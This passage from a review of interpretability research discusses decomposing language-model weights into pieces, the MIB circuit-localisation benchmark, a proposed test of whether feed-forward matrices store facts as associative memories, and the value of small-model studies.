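The two pieces partly fit this pattern. They were important for over 96% of tokens, but the 67-million-parameter model encodes positions by rotating keys and queries instead of adding position vectors. Other pieces were more selective, including a pair that connected "it" with verbs such as "is".

The decomposition doesn't yet explain the whole model. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the important pieces, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training. A long enough search could also find combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal drastically changed the output. Each piece belongs to a single matrix, so a memory spread over several layers appears as several pieces unless researchers group them afterwards. The researchers also left out the embedding and unembedding, where the facts in a geometric memory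 would be stored.

### Decomposing larger models

The online announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes its method as more or less ready for larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tried that method on single matrices from three pretrained models and compared it with their own, which trains the pieces of a matrix to reproduce the matrix's output directly and ties each piece to a feature of the model's activations.

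To see whether pieces had a recognisable meaning, they gave a language model four texts that activated a piece and one that activated a different piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Model | Parameters | Method of Cao and colleagues | Method of Bushnaq and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 billion | 62% | 20% |
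| Qwen-3-8B | 8 billion | 57% | 22% |

The older method's results on the two larger models are no better than guessing. The newer method's pieces also allowed more targeted changes. When Cao and colleagues removed the pieces linked to one feature in Qwen-3-8B, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random pieces, compared with 0.9 times for the older method.

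They also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small and found pieces corresponding to several known steps of the task about John and Mary. Removing one query piece and one key piece from the weights greatly weakened the attention pattern of a head that helps rule out the repeated name.

However, Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that the pieces add up to the original weights. They also used on/off switches to control which pieces act on each token, which a weight matrix lacks. Their pieces may therefore describe what a matrix does on typical text without showing what it stores. Even a perfect decomposition would only find candidate memories, so to test a prediction, researchers would still have to write down the expected pairs before looking at the pieces.

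### What a benchmark can check

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a shared benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms. Its tasks are completing sentences with the right name, simple arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question, and its four pretrained models range from 117 million to 8 billion parameters.

One part scores circuits by how well they reproduce the full model's behaviour:

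f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures how far a model's output favors the original prompt's answer over an altered prompt's answer. N is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else patched from the altered prompt, and ∅ is the model with everything patched. If m is 4 for the full model, −4 for the fully patched one and 2 for the circuit, the score f is 0.75. Researchers compute f for circuits of many sizes, so they can't favor a method by picking the size at which it scores best.

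On the name task in Llama-3.1 8B, the best circuits differed from the full model by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.74 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues also trained a fifth model to contain a known circuit. In that model, the best method ranked a true connection above a false one 81% of the time, and some methods that did equally well on Llama scored lower. A circuit can therefore closely reproduce a model's behaviour without giving much assurance that it contains the right connections.

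The other part of the benchmark tests whether a model represents an intermediate step. For multiple-choice science questions, the researchers looked for a representation of the right answer's place in the list, much like the feature in Chinchilla. They transferred this supposed representation from one prompt to another and checked whether the answer changed as expected. At the best layer, it did in 88% of cases for Gemma-2 2B and 84% for Llama-3.1 8B. For carrying a one in addition, the best result in Llama was 65%.

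MIB can check claims about where a mechanism is and which intermediate values it uses. It has no list of pairs for any weight matrix, so a method can do well on it without showing that the weights are associative memories.

### A test of the outer-product claim

A direct test could examine the output matrix W of a feed-forward layer in the lower or middle part of a pretrained model, where earlier experiments found strong effects on factual recall. It would start with facts the model recalls correctly, such as the capitals of countries, and split them into one set for preparing the test and another for running it.

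For each subject i, researchers would record the neuron activations at the last token of its name and average them over several sentences. This gives the input vector uᵢ. For each answer j, they would find the direction in the layer's output that most increases the answer's logit. This direction, aⱼ, depends on later layers but not on W, and they would estimate it only from the preparation set. The score of answer j for subject i is

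Sᵢⱼ = aⱼᵀ W uᵢ

If W were a plain sum of outer products aₗuₗᵀ at equal strength, the scores would be proportional to

Ŝᵢⱼ = Σₗ (aⱼᵀaₗ)(uₗᵀuᵢ)

This predicts which answer should score highest and which wrong answers should come closest to it. Training may have reduced the interference between similar subjects, so the order of the wrong answers matters more than their exact scores.

Next comes a comparison with shuffled pairs, and it matters how researchers shuffle them. Suppose the measured scores were as follows:

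| | Paris | Rome | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Italy | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Japan | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

The correct country-capital pairs average 1.9. Moving every capital to a different country lowers the average to about 0.7, but exchanging only Paris and Rome lowers it to just 1.6. Most of the drop to 0.7 therefore comes from no longer pairing European countries with European capitals, so it isn't strong evidence for stored facts. The shuffles should exchange answers only between similar subjects.

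The researchers would then remove single associations from the weights and see whether the model still recalls those facts. Write âᵢ for the right answer's direction scaled to length one, and sᵢ = âᵢᵀWuᵢ. With the matrix C that ROME uses to account for overlapping inputs, the edited weights are

W′ = W − sᵢ âᵢ(C⁻¹uᵢ)ᵀ / (uᵢᵀC⁻¹uᵢ)

This edit removes only what the probe found, whereas ROME inserts a new answer. If the later layers respond as expected, the right answer's logit should fall by Sᵢᵢ. Removing an equally large amount in the direction of a similar wrong answer should do less harm, and recall of other facts should barely change. A second run with the later layers' outputs held fixed would show how much of the loss those layers normally repair.

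| Result on held-out facts | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| The right pairs beat the shuffles, and removal lowers the logit as predicted | W stores these pairs, and the model uses them |
| The right pairs beat the shuffles, but removal has little effect | Later layers compensate for W or cancel its output |
| No single layer passes, but the scores summed over several layers do | The memory is spread over layers |
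| No group of layers passes, but the answers are readable from the embeddings | The embeddings may hold the facts |

A failure could also mean that the researchers chose the wrong vectors. To check this, they could insert a few facts with ROME and see whether the probe detects them. The probe should also find little for facts the model gets wrong.

Researchers could repeat the test on the Pythia models from Trott's study. The smallest models store few facts, so any trend would depend mostly on the two larger sizes, with 160 and 410 million parameters. From the results, they could predict how far the right pairs should outscore the shuffles in models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and publish the prediction before testing those models. It would count against the claim if the right pairs stopped outscoring the shuffles as models grew, but not if the layer with the highest scores differed between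 runs.

### Is small-model research worth its cost?

The case for small models rests partly on universality, the idea that different models learn similar mechanisms. Chughtai and colleagues argue that if this holds, insights from small models will transfer to the models people use. Their result was mixed, but it is compatible with something like a periodic table of mechanisms, of which each model learns a few. Small models also let researchers control the data, repeat training with dozens of random seeds and check every weight.

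Chughtai and colleagues write that if universality is false, researchers should move to automated methods that can interpret the models of real interest directly. Their kind of analysis takes a lot of manual work, and its results can be misleading. Mueller and colleagues warn that GPT-2 small may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models. The 70-million-parameter model that Yin and Steinhardt tested was also a poor guide to larger ones.

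Some critics doubt that complete explanations are possible at any useful size. In the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a commenter argued that transformers don't seem sparse enough for explanations built from a few active parts, though such explanations might exist for small transformers.

Working directly on large models also has problems. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few active features. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, these networks could extract features from models with billions of parameters. But in tests by Mueller and colleagues, the features were no better than the raw coordinates of the activations for locating intermediate steps.

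Large-model tools cannot replace the small-model work on associative memory, because they don't identify which pairs a matrix should contain. The two-layer model supplies the list of pairs that the proposed test needs, but this benefit depends on someone running the test. Another proof about frozen random embeddings adds little to what we know about large models unless it also predicts something researchers can measure in one.
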